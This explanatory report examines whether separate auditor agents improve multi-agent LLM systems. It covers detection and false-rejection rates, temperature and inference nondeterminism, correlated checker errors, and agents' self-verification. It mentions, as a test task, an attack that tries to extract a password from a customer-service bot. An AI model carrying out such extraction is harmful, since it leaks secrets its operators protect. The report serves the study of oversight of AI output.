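# Auditor agents in multi-agent LLM systems: does a separate validator catch failures that a single agent misses?

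## What is an auditor agent, and how can one tell whether it helps?

An auditor agent is a part of an AI system that accepts or rejects work another part has produced. Such systems run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT. A language model becomes an agent when another program runs it in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, calls a tool such as a database search, reads the result and chooses again until the task ends. Developers often run several agents together, each with a different role. Adding an auditor is one of the simplest ways to divide the work, and developers do it in the hope that a separate checker will catch mistakes that the agent doing the work would let through.

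### The parts and their jobs

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a blender arrived broken, and the agent looks up the order and drafts an $80 refund. This agent is the generator, which produces the answer, plan, code or action that needs checking. Before the refund is issued, the auditor compares the draft with the order record and the shop's policy and returns a verdict of accept or reject. The auditor is also called a "validator" or "verifier" in many papers. The controller is the program that passes the draft between the two and acts on the verdict. After a rejection, it can send the draft back for revision, hand the case to a person, or end the task with no refund and a stated reason, which is called an abstention.

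A critic only gives advice. It might comment that the draft ignores the 30-day return window, but the generator decides whether to revise. An auditor's objection stops the payment if the controller enforces it. The same model with the same instructions can therefore be a critic in one system and an auditor in another.

Some auditors, called gates, are written as program code, such as a rule that no refund may exceed the price paid. Others, called judges, are language models, which can assess things that are hard to write as a rule, such as whether the policy covers the damage a customer describes.

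*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) describes a working system, CrossAudit, that has all of these parts. A generator writes a set of files. Coded checks run over the files, and then a judge from a different vendor reads them and grades each of its findings as blocking or advisory. The advisory findings serve as a critic's comments. Program code computes the verdict. A failed coded check always blocks the work, while a blocking finding from the judge alone either blocks it or sends it to a person, depending on a setting. The generator then has three rounds of revision by default.

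Some systems give their checker less power. *ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026) describes a pipeline that writes exam questions for actuaries. One agent drafts the question, another writes the wrong options, and a verifier that never writes content passes or fails the result. A failed item gets one repair and one re-check. About 15% of items still failed after that. The pipeline flagged these items but kept them, so by the definitions above, the verifier's final verdict is closer to advice than to an audit.

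### Where the design comes from

Long before computers, offices had one clerk enter a payment and another approve it. Developers of language-model systems came to a similar arrangement in 2023 by two routes. The first used several agents. MetaGPT gave agents the different jobs of a software company, and AutoGen offered a general toolkit for conversations between agents. Schmidt names both as forerunners of the split between generator and checker. The second route used a single model. In Self-Refine, a model writes a draft, comments on it and rewrites it. In Reflexion, an agent keeps written notes on a failed attempt and reads them before the next one. By 2025 the checker had become standard enough that *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents for scientific research, counted a verifier among the four core components of such an agent, along with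 the planner, the memory and the set of available actions. In that scheme, the work repeats until the verifier confirms the result.

The office analogy holds only partly, because two clerks have different knowledge and habits, while two agents may be the same model with different instructions and the same gaps. Schmidt gives this as a reason to use a different model for the verifier, since an agent that drafts a question and then declares it correct is prone to missing the same errors in both steps. CrossAudit is stricter and will not run if its configuration names the same vendor for both roles. Whether that rule helps and how much separation a checker needs are empirical questions.

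Some businesses already use one AI to check the facts in another's output. In November 2026 Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reported on research by the firm GWI into this practice among UK business leaders. Of the leaders surveyed, 56% had made a major decision on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Barry (2025), in *Can AI Systems Police Themselves?*, wrote that some organisations use other models to review AI output because people cannot review it as fast as it arrives. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by a company that sells tools for building agents, 53.3% reported using language models as judges and 59.8% reported human review. Those figures cover agent evaluation in general, including testing before release, so the share of firms that require a judge to approve each output before it is used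 could be much lower.

### Four outcomes and three rates

Suppose the shop's agent drafts 100 refunds and 30 of them are wrong, because the amount is off or the customer is owed nothing. The auditor rejects 60% of the wrong drafts and 10% of the correct ones. Every draft then falls into one of four cells.

| | Auditor rejects | Auditor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Draft is wrong (30) | Error caught: 18 | Error missed: 12 |
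| Draft is correct (70) | False alarm: 7 | Correct work delivered: 63 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the auditor rejects, here 18 of 30, or 60%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, here 12 of 30, or 40%. These two rates always add up to 100%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects, here 7 of 70, or 10%.

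The phrase "false positive" has two opposite meanings in this literature. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) treat acceptance as the positive result, so their false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepted. Dong treats a flag as the positive result, so his false positive is a correct program that the auditor flagged. The refund auditor has a false positive rate of 40% under the first definition and 10% under the second.

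What the shop mostly wants to know is how far it can trust a refund that has passed. The auditor accepted 75 drafts, of which 63 are correct, and 63 out of 75 is 84%. Without the auditor the figure was 70%. In general, let *p* be the share of the generator's outputs that are correct, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false rejection rate. Then

$$\text{share of accepted outputs that are correct} = \frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f) + (1-p)(1-d)}$$

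The numerator is the correct work that gets through, and the denominator is everything that gets through. With *p* = 0.7, *d* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.1, this is 0.63 / 0.75, or 0.84 again.

The share of accepted drafts that are correct rises above *p* exactly when *d* is larger than *f*, as long as the generator is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. An auditor that rejected a quarter of all drafts at random would have *d* = *f* = 0.25. It would catch a quarter of the errors, but the accepted drafts would be no more likely to be correct than unaudited ones. A detection rate therefore means little without the false rejection rate.

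An auditor's value also depends on how accurate the generator is. If the same auditor checks a generator that is right 95% of the time, about 97.7% of the drafts it accepts are correct, up from 95% without the auditor. Out of 100 drafts, it rejects 12.5 on average, and 9.5 of those are correct. About three in four of its objections are therefore false alarms, compared with 7 in 25 with the earlier generator.

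Seven of the 25 drafts that the shop held back were correct. If the controller abstains on all 25, customers receive 63 correct refunds instead of 70, and 12 wrong ones instead of 30. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful a wrong refund is compared with a missing one, which the 84% doesn't measure.

The generator can also try again until the auditor accepts an answer. Lu and colleagues designed their main measure, "verifier gain", for this case. It is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's own accuracy, which for the shop is 84% minus 70%, or 14 percentage points. They argue that if the generator can retry without limit and has some chance of a right answer each time, final accuracy approaches the share of accepted answers that are correct, or 84% for the shop. They tested this prediction on 144 pairings of generator and verifier, with up to ten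 attempts per problem. Predicted and actual gains correlated more strongly at ten attempts than at three.

That prediction works best when errors are random, because retrying helps far more with slips than with things the generator cannot do. Suppose the refund agent always gets the same 70 cases right and the same 30 wrong. Each retry on a hard case yields another wrong draft, and sooner or later the auditor accepts one. The shop ends with 70 correct refunds and 30 wrong ones, the same as without an auditor. Lu and colleagues exclude this extreme by assuming that a right answer is always possible, but a generator that is nearly always wrong on certain problems comes close to it.

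### Numbers that look like detection rates

Filling in the table requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and that knowledge has to come from outside the auditor. Dong used programs with hidden tests. The auditor read the task, the visible tests and the code, and the hidden tests afterwards determined whether the code was defective. Many reports on auditors have no such reference and give a different figure instead.

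One of these is agreement. *AutoAnalysis*, a system whose agents select and summarise research on how people work with AI, has an audit agent from a different model family. According to *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the auditor agreed with 90% of the screening agent's decisions and 83% of the reviewing agent's. Agreement is a useful sanity check, but an auditor that approved everything would agree 100% of the time and detect no errors. The refund auditor, which does help, agrees with the generator on only 75 drafts in 100.

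A high number of objections can make an auditor look more useful than it is. Schmidt reports that the verifier in ActuBench flagged more than three in five draft questions, far more than any self-check had flagged in preliminary trials, and interprets this as a sign that independent verification works. That may be right, but a stricter checker would also flag more questions, and the flag rate alone cannot distinguish real errors from false alarms.

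Even a reference answer can be wrong. In a test on scientific results, Dong's auditor objected to 12 of 74 items that were supposed to be clean. Scoring against the reference answers alone would have counted all 12 objections as false alarms, but reading each one showed that 8 had identified real defects, introduced by accident when the test was built.

### What to compare an auditor with

Good rates show that a checker is useful, but not whether it helps because it is separate. Testing that requires running the same tasks under other arrangements: no check, a self-check, a review in a fresh context, a review by a different model, and a single agent with as much computation as the audited system used.

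With no check, the user receives the generator's first output. The 70% in the refund example comes from this baseline. Comparing against it rules out the possibility that the delivered work is good only because the generator is.

In a self-check, the generator reviews its own work in the same conversation, perhaps after being told to look over the draft again. If this catches as much as a separate auditor does, the gain comes from the second look and the auditor adds nothing. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a design in which the generator may review its own work but cannot declare a cycle of work finished. Only an evaluator running as a separate process can do that, and it checks the operational database, version history and web analytics instead of the generator's conversation. When the generator writes that the metrics improved, the evaluator can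 look them up. This evaluator has two advantages over a self-check, its separation and its access to the records, so a test of separation alone would give the self-check the same records.

Fresh-context review uses the same model in a new session that lacks the conversation behind the work. Comparing it with a self-check isolates the effect of that conversation, in which the model has already argued for its answer. Lu and colleagues use "self-verification" to describe one model both solving a problem and checking the solution, but their checker receives only the problem and the answer. This report therefore counts their procedure as fresh-context review, and their results provide little evidence about a model that checks itself mid-conversation.

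A test of cross-model review should change only the model that does the reviewing. *Gym-Anything* (2026), a project that turns ordinary software into practice environments for agents, compared audits by the model that had built an environment with audits by a different model, using identical instructions and checklists. On one application, both models found the main fault, which was that three of five tasks relied on data that no step ever loaded. The different model also found three problems that the first had missed, including a file that was not at the location given in the task description. The comparison covered only three applications, so it is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measurement of its effect. The second model may also simply have been the better checker. One way to address this is to swap the roles, as Lu and colleagues did by having each of a dozen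 models check its own work and the work of all the others. In Dong's comparison between vendors, the two auditors also differed in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next word, so Dong does not attribute the result to the change of vendor.

Designers most easily forget to compare an auditor with a single agent given the same amount of computation. An auditor requires extra model calls, and extra calls can help by themselves. Dong's auditor blocked 10.7% of defective programs when it read each one once. When it read each program eight times and any one reading could block it, the auditor caught 30.0% of defective programs but also blocked 16.0% of correct ones. This change added no new agent or model. A single agent might use the same amount of computation for a longer attempt, or for several attempts and a vote. If an auditor can't beat that, the results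 show only that extra computation helps.

Few experiments keep everything else equal between the systems they compare, but *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) states what its two systems shared. It compared an agent with a single call to the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both could submit test inputs directly or write a program to generate them. Only the agent could run a candidate test against a trusted solution, see the result and revise. Using the same model rules out model differences as an explanation, but repeated trials and revisions also use more computation than one call, so any advantage must be attributed to the combination of feedback, revision and extra computation.

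Small samples make all of these comparisons uncertain. If the refund auditor caught 18 of 30 wrong drafts in a trial, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. Another auditor that caught 15 of a different 30 might be just as good.

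## How are the generator, critic and auditor configured, and does temperature zero make an auditor deterministic?

The developer of the refund auditor has to choose its instructions, model and temperature, what it may read, which tools it can use and whether its verdict is binding. Developers often give the checker a low temperature, sometimes zero, and some then call it deterministic. Three published systems illustrate these choices, and they differ in which role has the low temperature.

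### Three systems and their settings

*WattCouncil* (Takrouri, Cuadrado and Takac, 2026) generates realistic synthetic records of household electricity use, because privacy rules make real ones hard to get. It assigns a different model to each of its six roles. The generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash, runs at a temperature of 0.7 to propose varied households. A cultural auditor judges whether a family's day fits the customs of the country, and a physical auditor checks the numbers. Both auditors run at 0.3 for consistency. An editor at 0.4 makes small repairs, and an approver at 0.3 checks them.

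The auditors grade problems as low, medium or high, but a "controller" makes the binding decision to accept the record, order a repair or start again. In WattCouncil the controller is a language model running at temperature 0.4, which is higher than the auditors' temperature.

Takrouri and colleagues describe one run in which the system needed 13 outputs for a single Irish household and wrote 14 drafts to get them. One draft had the heating on in summer. The physical auditor rated this as a high-severity problem, the controller ordered a new draft with no summer heating, and the new draft passed. The team did not measure how many implausible records the auditors let through. Summer demand came out low, and they suggest this may be because repeated rejections kept switching off the heating and cooling.

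*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the second system, ARCADE, which uses agents arranged like a court to detect hateful posts that combine a picture and text. A gatekeeper at temperature zero scans for open slurs and symbols, then sends the post to a short or a long trial. A prosecutor and a defender argue at 0.8, so that they explore more readings of the post. A judge at 0.1 then reads the post and the arguments and gives the verdict. The prosecutor is instructed to be "maximalist, hyper-vigilant, and strict", while the defender may rebut only with explicit evidence. ARCADE has no generator in the usual sense, but the judge serves as the auditor, and the prosecutor's accusations are the work it reviews.

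Sun and colleagues also swapped models between the roles. ARCADE classified 80.0% of posts correctly with a strong model in every role, 73.8% with a strong judge and weak advocates, and 70.3% with a weak judge and strong advocates. They conclude that the judge is the bottleneck. The gap between the two mixed configurations is about 40 posts out of 1,178, from a single run, so it supports that conclusion only modestly.

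*ExecuGraph* (Deekshith, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes code for textbook programming problems. All its roles run on one model, with the generator at temperature 0.0 and the reviewer at 0.2, the reverse of WattCouncil's order. In an early version, confident but wrong reviews blocked correct code, so the team made reviews advisory, which makes the reviewer a critic in the terms used here. A program now runs the code against tests and accepts it only if it passes.

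When Deekshith and colleagues removed the reviewer, the pass rate stayed at 76.7% on 30 problems with two runs each. In the published algorithm, the reviewer's comments can't affect the result, because they aren't used in the acceptance decision or passed to the generator, which bases its next attempt on the problem, the plan and the error output from the failed run. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a reviewer's advice would help a generator that received it.

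| | WattCouncil | ARCADE | ExecuGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces the work | Generator, 0.7 | Prosecutor and defender, 0.8 | Generator, 0.0 |
| Checks the work | Two auditors, 0.3 | Judge, 0.1 | Reviewer, 0.2, and executed tests |
| Models | A different one per role | One for the advocates, various for the judge | One for all roles |
| What the checker reads | The draft record | The post and the debate | The code, without the problem statement |
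| Binding decision | A model, 0.4 | The judge | The tests |

What the checker reads, also listed in the table, deserves as much attention as the temperatures. ExecuGraph's reviewer doesn't receive the problem statement, so it can notice a crash but can't easily tell when working code solves the wrong problem. ExecuGraph is also the only one of the three in which a checker can run anything.

Designers disagree less about temperature than it seems, because they tend to give a low temperature to whichever role they think needs precision. For code, that includes the generator. *STARK* (2025), which describes a team of agents that speeds up code for graphics chips (GPUs), argues that planning benefits from a high temperature, which produces new strategies, while writing the code needs a low one.

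The argument is plausible, but no published experiment seems to isolate the effect of giving each role its own temperature. The WattCouncil team tested different sources of weather data, the ARCADE team varied the rounds of debate, the gatekeeper and the models, and the ExecuGraph team removed roles and retries. The closest experiments change the temperature of a whole team. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared a group of equals with a group under a leader at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, and the equals produced more diverse ideas at all three. In *AgentRouter* (2025), a system that combines several agents to answer questions, temperatures between 0.3 and 0.6 worked best. The builder of the refund auditor cannot tell from either result whether 0.3 for the auditor and 0.7 for the generator beats 0.3 for both.

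### What temperature does to a verdict

A language model gives every possible next word a score, and temperature controls how the scores become probabilities. (Strictly, models choose tokens, which can be parts of words.) With scores $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_N$ and temperature $\tau$, the probability of word $i$ is

$$P(\text{word } i) = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{e^{s_1/\tau} + e^{s_2/\tau} + \cdots + e^{s_N/\tau}}$$

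Dividing by a temperature below 1 stretches the gaps between the scores, so the top-scoring word takes a larger share.

Suppose the refund auditor has read an incorrect draft and is about to write its verdict. It gives "accept" a score of 2, "reject" 1 and "escalate" 0.

| Next word | Score | τ = 1.0 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| accept | 2 | 66.5% | 77.1% | 96.4% | 99.995% |
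| reject | 1 | 24.5% | 18.5% | 3.4% | 0.005% |
| escalate | 0 | 9.0% | 4.4% | 0.1% | almost 0% |

Lowering the temperature never changes how the words rank in probability. This auditor wrongly scores "accept" above "reject" for the bad refund, so lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.1 makes its error almost certain, cutting the chance of a rejection from about one in four to about one in 22,000. If the two scores were swapped, the same change would raise the chance of a catch from 66.5% to nearly 100%. The effect of a low temperature on the overall detection rate therefore depends on how many wrong drafts the auditor scores higher for "reject" and how many it scores higher for "accept".

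Real auditors usually write some reasoning before the verdict, and the temperature applies to every word of it. One different word early on can change the reasoning that follows, so temperature's effect on the verdict is harder to predict than in the table.

### Temperature zero on a hosted model

The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so software picks the top-scoring word every time instead. This removes the random draw, but the output can still vary because a hosted model's scores can differ slightly from run to run.

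The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model adds a huge number of values to produce each word. When two words are almost tied, a tiny change in one sum can reverse their order, and the model then bases the rest of its output on the new word.

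Engineers used to explain this mainly by the fact that GPUs run many calculations in parallel, which finish in an unpredictable order. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that this explanation was incomplete. Multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time. Some GPU routines do add numbers in whatever order they arrive, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out, but processing a prompt usually involves none of them.

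The bigger cause is batching. A server processes requests from many customers together, in groups whose size depends on how busy the service is. The fastest way to add up the numbers depends on the size of the group, so the order of the additions changes with it. The refund auditor's verdict can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the service at that moment. Willison, a software developer, blogged about the work and quotes its observation that the same thing happens on other kinds of chip.

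Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs, according to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's developer forum. After the lab rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the result, all 1,000 outputs were the same. The change increased the time for a test job from 26 seconds to 42.

Fixing the random seed doesn't solve this problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed makes the random choice among words repeatable only after the model has scored them, and batching changes those scores.

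Caching, like batching, can make identical requests produce different answers. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes tests of caching that sent every request alone, so that batches could not vary. Servers often save their work on the opening of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way. This changes how many words the model processes in one pass, which changes the arithmetic. This is likely to happen with an auditor, because all its prompts might begin with the same refund policy.

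Many large models are also "mixtures of experts", in which a small router sends each word to a few of many specialised sub-networks. A rounding difference can change a close routing decision and send the word to different sub-networks. In designs that limit how many words an expert can take at once, other customers' words can also fill the available places. Repeatable output is still possible with routing. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, got output that didn't vary with the batch from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts.

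The slowdown from making output repeatable has shrunk quickly. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, both adopted the Thinking Machines approach. In January 2026, *LLM-42* (2026) reported that a single request needing repeatable output forced its whole batch onto slower routines and cut throughput by 56%. By August, *CoRun* (2026) had kept the fast routines and controlled the size of the batches instead, which raised throughput by 15–324% over the earlier method. In November, Xin and colleagues brought the time per word down to 1.04–1.17 times that of the standard settings, compared with 1.67–10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. A company that runs its own auditor can now get repeatable output with a fairly small slowdown, but one that rents a model depends on the provider to offer it.

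Some frontier models no longer accept a temperature setting, including Claude Opus 4.7, which launched on 16 April 2026 according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* page. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, tells its customers that it will ignore any temperature they set for this model. A developer's forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, reports that Anthropic's own interface returns an error instead. The error is safer because the developer notices it. If a service silently ignores the setting, the auditor's output still varies even though its configuration file sets the temperature to zero.

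### An auditor can repeat the same mistake

Repeatability is useful because it lets the shop reproduce a disputed verdict and lets developers rule out chance when results change after an update. But a perfectly repeatable auditor can still be wrong, and if it accepts a wrong refund once, it will accept that refund every time.

Repeatability also covers only identical inputs. Deekshith and colleagues cite JudgeSense, a benchmark that rewords a judge's instructions without changing their meaning. When thirteen models judged whether texts were coherent, the new wording reversed between 8.5% and 61.3% of the verdicts, depending on the model. An auditor could give the same answer 1,000 times to one wording of the shop's policy and a different answer to another.

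*REPOAUDIT* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a rare test of an auditing agent at several temperatures. The agent searches large software projects for three kinds of memory bug. One part of it traces values through the code, function by function, and a validator discards bug reports that describe an impossible sequence of events. The team ran the agent on 15 projects with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the table, precision is the share of reported bugs that were real, and recall is the share of 21 previously known bugs that the agent found again.

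| Temperature | Real bugs reported | False reports | Precision | Known bugs found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 11 | 78.4% | 21 of 21 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 38 | 12 | 76.0% | 21 of 21 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 38 | 12 | 76.0% | 20 of 21 | 95.2% |
| 0.75 | 33 | 11 | 75.0% | 18 of 21 | 85.7% |
| 1.0 | 35 | 13 | 72.9% | 19 of 21 | 90.5% |

Temperature zero looks best, but the samples are small. The drop in recall from 100% to 90.5% amounts to two bugs, and recall was lower at 0.75 than at 1.0. Precision fell by 5.5 percentage points between 0 and 1.0, but with about 50 reports at each setting, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a 22-point loss to an 11-point gain. An experiment would need roughly 1,500 errors at each temperature to distinguish a 60% detection rate from a 65% rate with reasonable confidence, or fewer if it used the same errors at every temperature. Guo and colleagues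 also changed the temperature of the whole agent, so their results don't show the effect on the validator alone.

When the team removed the validator, false reports rose from 11 to 38, while the number of real bugs stayed at 40. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1.0 added only two false reports.

The 100% recall figure covers only bugs that earlier researchers had already published, so it doesn't mean the agent found everything. With DeepSeek R1 in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same agent reported 46 real bugs instead of 40. One that Claude missed was a memory leak that occurs only when the program fails to get the memory it requests, because Claude overlooked the branch of code that handles this failure. If Claude's output had been perfectly repeatable, running it again would have missed the same bug.

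A very low temperature can also make an agent repeat itself when it works in many steps. *GPTNT* (2026) describes a benchmark based on a cooperative bomb-defusal game. In early trials at temperatures of 0.3 or below, the agents got stuck repeating the same unproductive thoughts and actions, so the benchmark uses 0.6. This probably doesn't affect an auditor that reads one draft and answers, but it may affect one that investigates with tools over many steps.

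### Several checkers that vary at random

Watts and Sokol took the opposite approach in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2026) and used the randomness. In their design, several copies of one checker vote on each draft at a temperature above zero. If too few approve, the generator writes new drafts until one passes. At temperature zero, the copies would nearly always vote the same way, so six votes would provide little more information than one.

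Watts and Sokol tested it with six checkers on two small tasks. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem and then faced a user who insisted on a wrong answer. Without checkers, it accepted the wrong answer or made another error in 62% of 100 trials. With them, 15.6% of 1,000 accepted answers were wrong. In the second, an attacker tried to get a password out of a customer-service bot running on GPT-3.5. The bot revealed it in 22% of 50 trials without checkers and in 3.2% of accepted replies with them. These are old models, and each task used a single prompt that the researchers had picked because it caused failures. They call the work a proof of concept.

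The arithmetic behind the vote is simple. If each checker approves a draft with probability $a$, independently of the others, the chance that at least $m$ of $n$ approve is

$$\sum_{i=m}^{n}\binom{n}{i}a^i(1-a)^{n-i}$$

On the maths task, the checkers approved right answers 73% of the time and wrong ones 21% of the time. A single checker with those rates would leave about 32% of accepted answers wrong, compared with 62% without a checker. Watts and Sokol give their threshold as four approvals out of six. By their formula, four approvals should leave 3.7% wrong and three should leave 15.5%. They print 15.5% as their prediction, and it almost exactly matches what they observed. The password task shows the same pattern. It seems likely that three approvals were enough in the actual runs, and that a threshold of four would have been stricter and more expensive. Each accepted maths answer in those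 runs cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one.

The formula also assumes that all wrong answers are equally easy to spot. When Watts and Sokol allowed each answer its own approval rate, the added cost of cutting the failure rate to a tenth on the maths task rose from 3.8 to about 9.9 times the cost of an unchecked answer. It rose because some wrong answers fool most of the checkers and survive the vote. If a wrong answer is approved more often than any right one, adding checkers can make the results worse.

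Statisticians have a standard way to measure how much repeated checks are worth when their errors go together. If $k$ checks have errors with an average correlation of $r$, they are worth

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent checks. When $r$ is 0 the errors are unrelated and all $k$ checks count in full. When $r$ is 1 every check makes the same errors and together they count as one.

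Suppose eight checkers review every refund. Each checker misses 40% of the wrong refunds, and a single rejection blocks the payment. Suppose also, for simplicity, that all eight give the same verdict on a share $r$ of the wrong refunds and err independently on the rest.

| Correlation *r* | Eight checks are worth | Wrong refunds that all eight miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.07% |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 4.1% |
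| 0.3 | 2.6 | 12.0% |
| 0.53 | 1.7 | 21.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 40% |

Even at a correlation of 0.1, the checkers let through about 60 times as many wrong refunds as independent checkers would. Adding more doesn't solve the problem, because the effective number of checkers can never exceed $1/r$, which is below two at a correlation of 0.53. More checkers can also block more correct refunds. If each one wrongly rejects 10% of correct refunds, eight independent checkers that can each block a payment would hold up 57% of them. This is why designs like Watts and Sokol's set a threshold for the vote.

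Xin (2026) measured the value of 0.53 in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*. The situation was somewhat different, with one program marking eight answers to each of 24,998 maths questions. Part of the correlation may reflect that some questions are harder than others. Kohli (2026), cited by Xin, studied a case closer to the refund example and found that a panel of nine language-model judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. By the formula, that is a correlation of about 0.44.

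Repeated readings by Dong's code auditor show the same effect. A single reading caught 10.7% of the defective programs, so eight independent readings would have caught about 60%. The eight actual readings caught half that many.

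## How many of its own errors does a single agent catch?

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) tested whether models could review and correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. The models struggled, and their accuracy sometimes fell after they tried.

Many models now run as agents that can execute their own code and read the error messages, which gives them outside feedback that Huang's models lacked. Developers also now train models to check and revise their work, using methods such as SCoRe and S²R. A separate auditor is only worth adding if it improves on what such an agent catches alone.

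### Agents that test their own work

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of their own errors ten agents caught on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. One task is to finish a half-written mathematical proof so that the program Coq accepts it. An agent running on the model GLM-5.2 wrote a complete proof and ran Coq, which reported an error on line 13. The agent rewrote the faulty step, ran Coq again and stopped when the proof passed.

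Scoring a self-check like this one requires knowing whether the agent's first complete solution was right before the agent changed it. The team located the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution, replayed its commands up to that point on a fresh machine, and ran the benchmark's official tests on the result. They then compared the test results, which the agent never saw, with what the agent's own first round of checks had found. Each agent attempted every task three times.

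| Measure | What it answers | Average | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking rate | How often does the agent test a complete solution? | 99.5% | 98.1–100% |
| Error-signal precision | When a check shows an error, how often is the solution really wrong? | 92.7% | 85.5–98.7% |
| Detection rate | How many wrong solutions does the first round of checks expose? | 61.4% | 48.9–71.5% |
| Pass reliability | When the checks show no error, how often is the solution right? | 51.5% | 29.8–67.3% |
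| Repair rate | Of the wrong solutions exposed, how many end up right? | 49.4% | 23.7–75.7% |

The agents tested their finished solutions almost every time, although the software that ran them didn't tell them to. When a test failed, the solution was nearly always wrong. Passing a test was much less informative, because only 31.9% of first solutions were right and the checks missed nearly four in ten of the wrong ones. A solution that passed was therefore about as likely to be wrong as right. The formula for the share of accepted outputs that are correct gives almost the same answer, 52%, with *p* = 0.319, *d* = 0.614 and a false rejection rate of about 10%.

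Catching an error helps the user only if the agent then fixes it. The first round of checks exposed 61.4% of wrong first solutions, and the agent repaired 49.4% of those, or about 30% of all wrong first solutions.

The agents fixed somewhat more than that. Their average accuracy rose from 31.9% for first solutions to 57.3% at the end of the run. This gain of 25.4 points equals about 37% of the first solutions that were wrong (68.1% of the total), after subtracting any correct solutions that the agents broke. The extra repairs probably came from errors that the agents missed in the first round of checks and caught in a later one.

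These averages hide a large difference between strong and weak agents.

| Model | First solution right | Wrong solutions exposed | Exposed errors repaired | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3% | 66.0% | 32.7% | 46.4% |
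| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |

The four strongest agents exposed a smaller share of their errors than the weaker ones. A likely reason is that weak agents make more blatant mistakes, such as a program that crashes immediately, while strong agents make mistakes that are harder to trigger with a quick test. The strong agents made up for this with better repairs. Calculated as before, they corrected between 56% and 62% of their wrong first solutions.

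A strong agent that checks its own work is a demanding baseline for an auditor. It fixes the easier errors before handing the work over, so the ones left for the auditor are harder to catch. An auditor that catches 60% of the errors in unchecked drafts may catch a much smaller share of those that remain after a self-check.

Luo and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.98 between agents' repair rates and their final accuracy. This doesn't establish that repair is the bottleneck, because successful repairs count towards final accuracy and a more capable model is likely to be better at both writing a solution and fixing it.

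Another weakness is that the detection rate counts an error as exposed if it was visible in the output of the agent's checks, even if the agent overlooked it. Agents may therefore have noticed fewer than 61% of errors in the first round, and some repairs may have failed because the agent never noticed the error. Three language models labelled the runs by majority vote, deciding where the first complete solution appeared and what the checks showed. On 20 runs whose labels people had reviewed and corrected, each model got all its scored labels right in 77–87% of cases.

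The team then trained three Qwen models to check their work better. Each model worked until it had a complete solution, then GLM-5.2 took over to test and repair it. Training the Qwen models on these takeovers raised their final accuracy by 9.7–16.9 points, compared with 1.1–8.6 points when they were trained to imitate GLM-5.2's own complete runs. The accuracy of their first solutions rose by 5.5 points on average, and the rest of the gain came from what the models did afterward. Fewer than 2% of the trained models' runs turned a right first solution into a wrong one. This method needs a second model only during training, so an auditor that improves on today's agents may add less to agents trained this way.

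### When a model can only look again

An agent in a terminal can find errors by running its work, but a model answering a question about a medical scan can usually only look at the scan again. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this second look helps.

Six models that read both images and text answered questions from five medical datasets, such as which organ a scan shows. Each model then received the image, the question and its own answer in a new session, and judged whether the answer was correct. The paper calls this self-verification, but this report calls it a fresh-context review.

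The models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers and rejected a little under a fifth of their right ones, so a rejection was only weak evidence that an answer was wrong. In one part of the study, the models answered about 41% of questions correctly. At that accuracy and with these rates, discarding the rejected answers would raise the share of correct answers only to about 44%.

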